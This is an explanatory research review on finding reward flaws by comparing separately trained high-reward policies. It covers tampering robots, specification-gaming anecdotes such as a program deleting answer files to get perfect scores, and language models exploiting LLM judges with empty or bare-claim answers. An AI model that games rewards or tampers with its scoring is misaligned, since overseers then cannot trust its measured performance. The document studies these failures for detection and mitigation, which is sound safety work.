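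This assumes that training finds the button. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, gave a simulated robot arm a similar loophole, a bonus of 50 for keeping its tip inside a small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movement is very unlikely to trigger the bonus, but ordinary training consistently found it once the arm's target fell inside the region. If only some runs find such a loophole, the proposal's selection rule can hide the problem. Robots that tamper earn 2 and those that don't earn 1, so a designer who discards every policy scoring well below the best would remove the robots that don't tamper, and the disagreement would disappear. It would be safer to compare the policies before discarding any.

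In version (d), each step on the button adds only 0.1, so tampering and reaching the corner both earn exactly 1. The robots may split between the two, but equal rewards don't guarantee a split or determine how many policies a designer must train to see the rarer behaviour. More tampering also doesn't always increase measured disagreement. The average distance is 0.74 in the harmless case and rises to 0.78 if a tenth of the robots hold the button, but it falls to 0.68 if half of them do, because the robots on the button all behave alike.

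The table compares this average with a simple outcome feature, the cell where the robot finishes.

| Version | Average occupancy distance | Chance that two robots finish in different cells | Robots that do what the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nothing else matters | 0.74 | 0 | All |
| (b) Forgotten fragile object | 0.74 | 0 | 52% |
| (c) Tampering pays more | 0 | 0 | None |
| (d) Tampering pays the same, and half the robots tamper | 0.68 | 0.5 | Half |

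The outcome feature removes the harmless variety in version (a) and shows the split in version (d). But it can't detect the broken object in version (b), because all the robots finish in the same corner.

The measured disagreement depends on the reward, the grid and the training procedure. Versions (a) and (b) share all three, so no calculation on the robots' recorded behaviour could distinguish them. Disagreement measures what the reward leaves unspecified. It can't show whether the reward is right, because that depends on the true objective, which is not part of the measurement.

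### What a direct comparison would need

Measuring whether a reward is right requires comparing it with another reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this properly. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by ten changes the numbers but not how the reward ranks policies. A reward made of tiny numbers is also numerically close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

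Their method builds on an earlier proof that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds reward when the agent enters a promising situation and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. The third shifts reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The method removes these differences and measures what remains. The resulting distance sets an upper and a lower limit on how much an agent could lose, in the worst case, by optimising one reward instead of the other. The distance between proxy and true reward would be zero in version (a) of the grid and positive in version (b). But calculating it requires the true reward, so the method can't be used when the true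 reward is unknown.

A designer may instead have a policy that people already trust, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues show what this adds. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r over the situations and actions of the trusted policy. They measure a new policy's distance from the trusted one by the chi-squared divergence χ², which grows quickly when the new policy does things that the trusted one rarely does. With each reward measured in units of its own standard deviation under the trusted policy, they prove that

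gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy gains 1 unit of proxy reward. If χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The distance supports a conclusion only because the designer also has a trusted policy and an estimate of r, which again depends on the true reward.

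The researchers also trained policies with a penalty, subtracted from the reward, for distance from the trusted policy. In a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, a sprinkler makes all the plants appear watered. The trusted policy had a true score of 5.86, and training on the proxy alone reduced it to 2.35. At the best-performing penalty strength, a chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised the score to 9.17, while one on action probabilities raised it only to 6.24. In the diabetes simulation, penalising differences in action never improved on the trusted policy, and the researchers prove that no such penalty can guarantee an improvement in general.

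Opryshko and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result in four small grids. They compared a cautious policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that hacked the recorded reward, and asked whether penalizing distance from the cautious policy could rank the true-reward policy first. The penalty's weight has to be small enough that the true-reward policy still ranks above the cautious one, yet large enough to cancel the hack's extra reward. No weight can do both when the hack's extra reward is large and the hack is no further from the cautious policy than the true-reward policy is.

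Opryshko and colleagues tested each grid with two ways of choosing actions and two measures of distance, giving sixteen combinations across the grids, with ten training seeds each. In nine combinations no seed had a suitable penalty weight, and in only two did every seed have one. In the worst grid, where a switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10, no seed had a suitable weight in any combination. The contrast between the two papers may partly arise because Laidlaw and colleagues trained new policies under the penalty, while Opryshko and colleagues ranked three existing ones. Even so, the grids show that a genuine improvement can differ from familiar behaviour as much as a hack does.

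### Disagreement in unfamiliar situations

These occupancy distances describe policies only in the situations where someone measured them. On the 6×6 grid, 25 cells offer a choice between right and down, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, fixed rules for choosing between those moves. From the usual starting cell, these rules produce only 252 paths. About a million of the rules lead along the top edge and then down the side, so the distance between any two of them is 0, even though many would take different paths if the robot started in the middle of the grid.

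Those differences are harmless if the robot only has to reach the corner, but they matter when policies have learned different goals. Suppose the robot is rewarded for reaching a green charging pad, which always stands in the far corner during training. The same 252 paths are best whether a robot seeks the pad or the corner, so differences between those paths don't reveal which goal it has learned. If the designer moves the pad to the bottom left cell, pad-seekers go straight down and stop after five moves, while corner-seekers continue to the far corner. The value bound still holds on the new layout, but the designer has to measure the occupancies again there, because a small distance between policies in training doesn't limit how much they differ on the new layout.

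Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this goal-environment ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between an intended goal and an unintended one if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations available in training. The unintended goal is a serious danger if there is some other set of situations in which every optimal policy for it does very badly on the intended goal. The researchers prove that when an environment is ambiguous in this dangerous way, a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in the training situations may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

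In the charging pad example, as in CoinRun, the problem is in the training situations. On the new layout, only the robot that reaches the pad receives reward, so adding such layouts to training would remove the ambiguity.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a looser, one-way definition. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which usually lies in one corner. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese, but the reverse need not hold. If the cheese lay on the only way to the corner, a mouse that ate it and stopped would achieve the goal of finding cheese but not that of reaching the corner. This maze would not be ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense. The distinction is useful for comparing policies because mice with different goals could behave differently in such a maze, even though the reward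 for cheese gives no reason to prefer either.

Their theorem about rarely distinguished goals also shows how large the loss can be. Suppose training mazes distinguish the goals so seldom that some acceptable policy seeks the corner. If 90 percent of later mazes distinguish the goals, and seeking the corner can reduce the return by more than 0.5 in each (out of a maximum of 1), that policy's average return can fall more than 0.45 short of the best, while other policies with almost the same training score may lose nothing.

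Ambiguity makes disagreement possible but does not guarantee it. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. It could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss some subtle faults later, both goals fit the training data equally well. Several trained agents might then disagree about the difficult code, as the robots may in version (d) of the grid, or all might learn to predict the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes in training and follows a pattern the agent can learn, the researchers prove that every sufficiently capable agent will predict the engineer's answers. These agents will all repeat the engineer's mistakes, much as all the robots hold the button in version (c).

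Policies can also diverge in an unfamiliar situation just because they no longer work well there. In one of Opryshko and colleagues' grids, crossing a certain cell is punished only when a supervisor is present. Showing the agent ten supervisors instead of one changed only what it saw, but its network's reward predictions became very inaccurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from competently pursuing an unintended goal. If two robots travel efficiently to different places, they have probably learned different goals, but robots that get stuck in different corners may only be navigating badly.

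## How are diverse high-reward policies found, and how many are enough?

The easiest way to get a varied group of policies is to repeat training with new seeds, but this may produce near-copies, and comparing those would reveal little disagreement. Designers can also change the model or its starting point, or add a reward for behaving differently from the other policies.

Ordinary training may produce little variety among policies. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar et al. (2020) trained six policies to move a point from one corner of a square arena to the opposite corner, and nearly all the runs followed the same straight path. The six policies shared one network, so policies trained separately from different seeds might have varied more, but nothing in the reward encouraged any policy to leave the straight line.

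Model size can affect variety too: in Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison, only the larger language models became more alike late in training.

Changing the starting checkpoint (a saved, partly trained model) can change behaviour much more than changing the random seed. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that OpenAI first trained to imitate videos of human players and then rewarded for obtaining items. A glitch in the game puts a useless item in the player's inventory without any crafting, and the reward function counted that item. Agents that started from the general imitation model learned to exploit the glitch and never got as far as making a pickaxe. Agents that started from a version specialised in the first minutes of human games did not exploit it. Training with twenty more seeds from the general model might have produced only agents that exploit the glitch. Crafting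 properly earns more in the long run, because real tools lead to further rewards, so a designer who kept only the top scorers would have discarded the agents that revealed the flaw in the reward.

### Rewarding policies for being different

Kumar and colleagues' own method, structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, trains a single network that receives a label z along with the situation. Each label stands for one policy. The aim is to

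maximise I(τ; z), subject to R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε for every z

Here τ is a run, and I(τ; z) is the mutual information between the run and the label, which measures how much watching the run reveals about the label. R(π_z) is the return of the policy with label z, R* is the best return, and ε is the margin. The policies must therefore be easy to tell apart, and each must belong to the high-reward set.

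Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary agent and use its best return as an estimate of R*.
2. At the start of each run, pick a label at random and keep it for the whole run.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from the situations that the policy visits.
4. If the run's return is within ε of R*, add a bonus at each step of log q(z|s) − log p(z), multiplied by a fixed weight. Here q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label in situation s, and p(z) is the probability of guessing it blindly.
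5. If the return is lower, give only the ordinary reward.

With five labels, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. A policy that visits the same places as the others earns a bonus of log 0.2 − log 0.2, which is 0. A policy that visits places no others visit earns up to log 1 − log 0.2, or about 1.6 per step. In the square arena, the six policies trained this way took clearly different paths to the goal.

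The researchers also trained five policies to run a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to a target and then pushed one of its joints. Without the push, returns ranged from −72 to −133. With a push of strength 300, they ranged from −223 to −1,239, and the policy that had done best in training came fourth. At strength 500, the policy that had done worst in training did best. The policies' training scores looked similar, but they coped very differently with the changed situation.

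Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, measure difference directly instead of through a discriminator. They describe each policy by a list of numbers ψ, the average values of chosen features during its runs, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. For n policies with values v₁ to vₙ, the method tries to

maximise ½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², subject to vᵢ ≥ α v* for every policy i

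The minimum depends only on each policy's nearest neighbour, so a policy that nearly duplicates another gains nothing by being far from the rest. The fraction α sets how good each policy must be. With α = 0.9, every policy must earn at least 90 percent of the best value, v*. The method estimates v* from one policy trained only on the task reward.

Each of the other policies earns a bonus for features it shows more than its nearest neighbour does. Suppose one policy keeps a walking robot's left foot on the ground all the time, while the policy's nearest neighbour does so half the time. The bonus rewards the first policy for keeping the foot down and the second for lifting it, so they move further apart. The method also adjusts the weight on the task reward for each policy, raising it when the policy's value is below the 90 percent threshold and lowering it when the value is above.

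With α = 0.9, the researchers obtained ten high-reward policies for making a simulated two-legged walker stand. With some policies, the walker stood on both legs. With others, it stood on one leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, spread its legs, or stamped. A designer who had rewarded only body height would learn from these policies that the reward doesn't specify how the walker should stand.

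Such methods can also fail to find variety that exists. Zahavy and colleagues compared several ways of balancing reward against difference, including Kumar and colleagues' rule of adding the bonus only above the threshold. With that rule, the bonus weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity in groups of other sizes. The test used Zahavy and colleagues' measure of difference, so it doesn't compare the two complete methods. But it does show that a diversity search may return similar policies because a setting was badly chosen, rather than because the reward determines the behaviour.

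### Keeping the best policy of each kind

MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, comes from evolutionary computation, where programs improve by random variation and selection. The user chooses a few behaviour features and divides the range of each into bands, which makes a map of cells. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) sets out the loop:

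1. Score some initial solutions and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. Pick a stored solution at random and make a randomly altered copy.
3. Run the copy to find its score and its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the solution already there.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In MAP-Elites, solutions compete only with others in the same cell, so a mediocre solution survives if it is the best in its cell. The algorithm therefore has no reward margin, and a designer who wants only high-reward solutions has to remove the low-scoring ones afterwards.

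*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) produced a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. When damage reduced the robot's performance, it tried promising gaits from the map and updated its predictions after each trial. It stopped when a gait's performance exceeded 90 percent of the highest performance predicted for any remaining gait.

In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note that MAP-Elites needs a great many trial runs, which take a lot of computation. They also argue that the best solutions for different cells probably lie close together in the space of possible designs, because good solutions have much in common. If so, making the networks' weights more varied does not reliably make their behaviour more varied, and the search has to measure behaviour directly.

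### Diversity from doubt about the reward

A method from June 2026 treats variety as a sensible response to not knowing the right reward. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward with a list of candidate rewards and a probability for each. Training draws several actions Y₁ to Yₙ from the policy, draws a reward R from the list, and counts only the action that does best under R. The objective is the average of this score:

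J(π) = E[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))]

Suppose that a guest wants tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2, and a robot serves tea with probability p. If it serves one drink, the chance of satisfying the guest is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is highest when the robot always serves tea. If it serves two drinks, chosen independently, and either may satisfy the guest, the chance is

1 − 0.8(1 − p)² − 0.2p²

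This is highest at p = 0.8, so the best policy now varies its choice. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when m candidate rewards are equally likely and each favours a different single action, the best policy chooses each of those actions with probability 1/m, for any n of 2 or more.

One test of the method used a language model that solved mathematics problems, with four rewards, each for correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. The new method produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate. The theory covers single decisions, such as a whole answer from a language model, rather than long sequences of actions.

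The method has a serious limitation for finding faults in a reward, because the variety it produces comes from doubts the designer has already listed. A designer who forgot that the house had a kitchen would not have listed a reward for cleaning it. The method can also leave out a doubt that was listed. If the guest wants tea with probability 0.6, coffee with 0.35 and juice with 0.05, the best policy with two drinks never serves juice.

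### What the searches have turned up

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. One concerns the six-legged robot, whose map had one feature per foot, the share of time that foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell where all six shares were zero would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

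Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. They class others as cases of faulty fitness functions (the equivalent of rewards in evolutionary search) or of "unintended debugging", where a search exploits an unknown bug or hardware fault.

| Task | What the search found | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Move quickly over the ground | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Faulty fitness function |
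| Repair a program that sorts lists | A program that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order | Faulty fitness function |
| Score highly in the video game Q*bert | A sequence of moves that stopped the game from advancing but kept adding points | Unintended debugging |
| Move a box with a gripper that researchers had disabled | A way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open | Unintended debugging |
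| Walk with every combination of foot contact | Walking on the elbows | Legitimate surprise |
| Drive towards a light | Spinning along a curved path | Legitimate surprise |

Only the gripper and the elbow-walker in this table came from MAP-Elites. The falling bodies and the empty list came from ordinary searches for a high score, which found these flaws because exploiting them was an easy way to score well. The collection can't show how often either kind of search finds a flaw, since its editors chose the best stories from 90 submissions.

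In one of the faulty-fitness cases, programs were supposed to produce output that matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to every candidate. Anyone comparing behaviour would have seen very different programs, most of which had done nothing improper, with the same top score. When policies share a scoring system, a single policy that tampers with it can change which policies appear to belong in the high-reward set.

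Whether a gait counts as an exploit or as legitimate depends on what the experimenters wanted, and judgements of similar behaviour can differ. Dharna and colleagues describe a two-legged humanoid robot whose training normally restarted whenever its torso dropped too low. When researchers removed that rule and searched for varied gaits, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting weaknesses in the environment. They call the six-legged robot's gait a similar exploit, although the 2018 collection had called it legitimate. Lehman and Clune worked on both papers. Either gait is acceptable if the robot only has to cover ground, but not if it has to carry a tray. A designer who compared policies trained under the restart rule would never have seen the robot slide along on its hips.

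Quality-diversity search, which includes MAP-Elites, can look for situations that reveal faults as well as for new policies. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) varied the simulator's starting conditions for trained policies. Their search sorted the runs by how the policy behaved and looked for the lowest-reward run within each kind of behaviour. A separate pass-or-fail test then identified the failures. On three tasks, two quality-diversity algorithms found more varied faults than an established policy-testing method, with no larger testing budget.

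This search could help a designer choose situations in which to compare policies, since their differences often don't show up on the training layouts. But it looks for low reward, which doesn't fit reward hacking, where the reward is high. To find a boat that circles for points, a designer would have to change the search target and use a pass-or-fail test that already counted circling as a failure.

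### How features and margins shape the result

The features a designer chooses determine which differences a search can find. The elbow-walker appeared because the map recorded foot contact. If the map had recorded only speed and direction, the elbow-walker would have competed with ordinary walkers for the same cell and probably lost to a faster one.

On the 6×6 grid with the forgotten fragile object, a map organised by finishing cell would keep only one of the 252 shortest paths. All of them earn the same reward, and MAP-Elites replaces a stored solution only with a better one, so the first path found would stay and the designer would have no second path to compare with it. If every path were equally likely to be found first, the stored path would have a 48 percent chance of hitting the object.

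The number of cells grows quickly as features are added. Dividing each of six features into five bands already makes 15,625 cells. Zahavy and colleagues tried features the network had learned as an alternative to joint positions and speeds, and the resulting policies were about as diverse on either measure. With learned features, the designer doesn't have to list features by hand, but training a network on a reward does little to make it represent things that don't affect that reward.

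The features can also be measured wrongly. A measure of difference is a proxy, so a search that maximises it can exploit it, just as it can exploit a reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a system that used MAP-Elites to collect varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that described the puzzles as needing difficult skills, and the second labelled them accordingly. Most of the cells filled with simple, unrelated scripts under those labels. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the second model.

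A loose margin lets in policies that are different only because they are worse. If reaching the corner of the grid earns 1, a robot that wanders off in one run out of ten has an average return of 0.9 and passes Zahavy and colleagues' usual threshold, even though its wandering is a mistake rather than another way to do the task. Zahavy and colleagues found that lowering the threshold reliably increased diversity, but a higher diversity score doesn't show how much of the increase is useful. Kumar and colleagues tested a method that rewards difference and ignores the task, and its varied policies only occasionally did the task.

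Simply adding a bonus for difference can make the reward margin even less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, under some bonuses, a varied policy with low reward ranks above a less varied one with higher reward. Kumar and colleagues partly avoid this by giving the bonus only to policies whose reward is near the best.

Too tight a margin can exclude the policies that behave properly. In Osei's cleaning task, binning dirt and hiding it earned nearly the same reward, so almost any margin would admit both. But the circling CoastRunners boat outscored human players by about 20 percent, so a boat that raced like a human would earn about 83 percent of the circling boat's score and fail a 90 percent threshold. The policies that passed might all circle. A designer could run the search at several margins and see which behaviours appear as the threshold falls. A large new group of policies that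 do the task in a consistent way deserves more attention than scattered individual mistakes.

### How many policies to train

If a share p of the policies that training produces show some behaviour, the chance that n independently trained policies all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, n must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Suppose that 25 of the 252 shortest paths on the grid share some behaviour and that training is equally likely to produce any path. Then p, the probability that a trained policy shows the behaviour, is 0.099, and the designer needs 29 policies. For rare behaviours, the designer needs roughly 3/p policies.

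| Share of policies with the behaviour | Policies for a 95% chance of seeing it | Policies for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 25 in 252 | 29 | 45 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 512 | 1,533 | 2,356 |

The last row uses a rate of 1 in 512 because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's batch of 512 agents contained one exceptional agent. If that is the true rate, more than a third of batches that size would contain none.

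By the same formula, if 20 policies all behave alike, a designer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only alternative behaviours that training would produce more than about 14 percent of the time. With 100 policies, the threshold falls to 3 percent.

These numbers assume that each policy is an independent draw, which is often untrue. Suppose a designer trains 20 seeds from each of five checkpoints, and whether a behaviour appears depends only on the checkpoint, as may have been the case in Minecraft. If a tenth of possible checkpoints lead to the behaviour, the chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, whereas with a hundred independent policies it would be almost certain to appear. The designer could raise the 41 percent by adding checkpoints, but not by training more seeds from the same five.

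Training does not find all good solutions equally often. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which robots could reach a light by steering smoothly towards it or by spinning their way there. Smooth steering needed finely balanced settings, while a very large range of settings produced spinning, so a random search was much more likely to find spinning. A behaviour shown by a tenth of all good policies may therefore appear in far fewer than a tenth of training runs.

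The arithmetic doesn't apply to methods that seek diversity, because they don't draw policies at random. If one of ten policies from Zahavy and colleagues' method stamps its feet, we can't infer how often ordinary training would produce stamping. One example is enough to show a designer that the reward permits a behaviour, but the designer needs ordinary training runs to estimate how likely the next robot is to show it.

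Kumar and colleagues do not establish how many policies a task needs. They prove that, in tasks with a finite number of situations and actions, every deterministic near-best policy is the best policy for some version of the task with different rewards or dynamics. A designer who knows nothing about how the true objective might differ from the proxy therefore has no grounds for leaving out any of these policies. Covering them all soon becomes impractical, since there are 252 shortest paths between opposite corners of a 6×6 grid and 3,432 on an 8×8 grid.

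### Differences that are hard to find

Training enough policies isn't sufficient if they differ only in rare situations. Shihab and colleagues prove how hard such differences can be to find in their hidden-branch task, where each of M equally rewarded policies behaves unusually on just one of M branches. An auditor receives one of these policies at random and must identify it. For each query, the auditor names a situation and learns exactly what the policy would do there.

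Suppose that the auditor makes n queries, where n is less than M. A query about an ordinary branch always gets the same answer, so the auditor learns nothing from it except that this branch is not the special one. Repeating a branch is pointless, so the best plan is to check n different ones. Two things can then happen:

- With probability n/M, one of the queries hits the special branch, and the auditor knows which policy it is.
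- With probability (M − n)/M, every query misses. The remaining M − n policies all fit the answers equally well, so the best guess is right with probability 1/(M − n).

The total chance of success is therefore

n/M + [(M − n)/M] × [1/(M − n)] = (n + 1)/M

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer before the first hit is the same. Choosing queries at random doesn't help either, because that only averages over fixed plans, none of which beats the bound. With 1,024 candidates, the chance of success after n queries is at most (n + 1)/1,024, so the auditor needs at least 921 queries for a 90 percent chance. If each query could rule out half the remaining candidates, 10 would be enough.

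The 6×6 grid is much easier to audit. An auditor can ask which way the robot moves from the start, step to the next cell and ask again, and will know the whole path after ten queries. The first answer rules out 126 of the 252 paths. With 256 hidden branches, almost the same number of candidates, the auditor would need 230 queries. Auditing is therefore hard because each observation reveals little, not because there are many policies. Shihab and colleagues deliberately built the hidden-branch task as a hard case and don't suggest that most tasks resemble it. They also prove that penalising distance from a trusted policy can shrink the set of candidates until those left are nearly indistinguishable.

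A designer who compares policies has an easier job than this auditor because the designer only needs to find one difference between them. With 1,024 branches and two policies that have different special branches, checking both policies on 700 branches gives a 90 percent chance of finding a difference. With 20 policies whose special branches all differ, 111 branches are enough for the same chance, though the designer has to check all 20 policies on each branch. Training more policies can therefore make a rare kind of disagreement easier to find, as long as their special branches differ. If all 20 policies had the same special branch, comparing them would reveal no difference, however many branches the designer checked.

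Real auditors usually see what a policy does on particular occasions rather than its exact probabilities. In Shihab and colleagues' noisy version, the auditor checks whether a policy behaves unusually in any one of M places. Each observation comes from a distribution p₀ in an ordinary place and from p₁ in the unusual place, if there is one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, β, is the average evidence one observation provides for telling p₀ from p₁.

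If the policy is normal, an auditor who makes N observations in a particular place gathers Nβ of evidence, on average, that this place is not the unusual one. The observations in all the places add up to n, so the average evidence per place is nβ/M. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on how different the auditor's records can look in the two cases, normal and unusual. Their total variation distance is at most √(nβ/2M). For any test, the false positive rate and the rate of missed faults add up to at least 1 minus that distance. To bring the sum down to one third, the distance must be at least two thirds, which requires

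n ≥ 8M/(9β)

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in all but one of 1,024 places, where it chooses the first with probability 0.54. Then β is about 0.0032, and any test needs at least 284,000 observations. Shihab and colleagues calculate a conservative budget of 22 million observations for a practical test that scans every place while controlling false alarms. Halving the shift in probability roughly quadruples both observation counts.

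Larger shifts take far fewer observations to detect. Shihab and colleagues trained policies on a simulated maze task, found that the policies' actions varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and then shifted the average action at a chosen point. With 160 candidate points and a shift of 0.1, the formula requires at least 7,100 observations, and their practical budget is about 203,000. With a shift of 0.5, these figures fall to about 280 and 8,100.

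## Do separately trained policies exploit the same flaw in a reward?

Comparing policies can't reveal a flaw that they all exploit alike, so the number of flaws it misses depends on how often separate training runs go wrong in the same way. Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago, because some critical systems rely on several programs not failing together.

### Programs written separately

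In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same job, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. If the programs' mistakes are unrelated, few inputs will cause two of them to fail at once, and the vote will correct nearly every failure. Some engineers also proposed testing programs without knowing the right answers, by running two of them on many inputs and assuming both were correct wherever they agreed. A designer who takes agreement between policies as a sign of a sound reward makes much the same assumption.

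Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities work alone from the same specification, each writing a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed.

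Suppose that program i fails on a share pᵢ of the tests, independently of the others. The chance that no program fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fail and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 shared failures in a million tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

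About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another fail on 37 of the same tests. Knight and Leveson suggested that shared mistakes may be the ones most likely to survive, because compilers and routine tests catch the unusual ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately.

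Failures can coincide too often and still leave plenty of disagreement. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure the researchers found. Comparing only two or three could have missed some.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, using different agents, language models and programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using several programming languages hardly helped. For each of the three languages, Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 inputs on which two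 or more programs in that language failed, so at least 416 inputs must have caused shared failures in all three. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

The choice of language model matters more. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44 percent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, but below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

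These programs shared mistakes even though nobody rewarded the mistakes. Reinforcement learning should produce more overlap, because it strengthens any mistake that pays.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Developers often train a language model with a second language model as the judge of its answers. Some judges will mark a mathematics answer correct when it consists only of an opening brace, "{", or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce an empty answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a flaw's exposure as

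exposure = 256 × (how often the starting policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

The factor 256 is the number of answers per training step, so exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern. In one run, the starting policy gave 2.13 percent of its answers as bare claims that its advanced algorithms had confirmed the result. The judge accepted 61 percent of these claims, for an exposure of 3.3. Another 0.59 percent merely asserted that a proof existed, and the judge accepted 90 percent of those, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the claims about algorithms first, although the judge accepted the claims about proofs at a higher rate.

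The 36 main runs used one small model as the policy and seven judges. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by 5 percentage points at two successive checks. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false acceptance rate alone would have predicted that first flaw in only six of the 12 runs, and the policy's habits in only two.

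The researchers deliberately made the starting policies different. The base model almost never produced these patterns (19 of 174,760 sampled answers), so they trained it further on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. They made three versions this way, varying how often each pattern appeared. Three runs from a model without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. When two runs against the same judge exploited different flaws first, the added patterns are the likely reason, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary runs that differ only in seed would diverge.

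If exposure determines which flaw a run exploits first, runs with the same starting policy and the same judge should usually start with the same flaw. Six further runs fit this prediction. The researchers planted only two patterns in these runs, in at most 3.8 percent of the examples. They used three combinations of patterns and judge, with two runs each, and prepared a separate starting policy for every run. Both runs in each pair exploited the same flaw first. But the researchers had chosen combinations with a clear gap in exposure, and runs might exploit different flaws first when exposure is nearly equal.

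Whether policies exploited a flaw depended on how hard the problems were. The training method, GRPO, compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem most other answers earn nothing, so an empty answer that the judge accepts scores well above the average, and training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy problem. With planted patterns, policies exploited a flaw in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Twenty policies trained on easy problems could therefore agree on honest answers even though the judge still had all its flaws.

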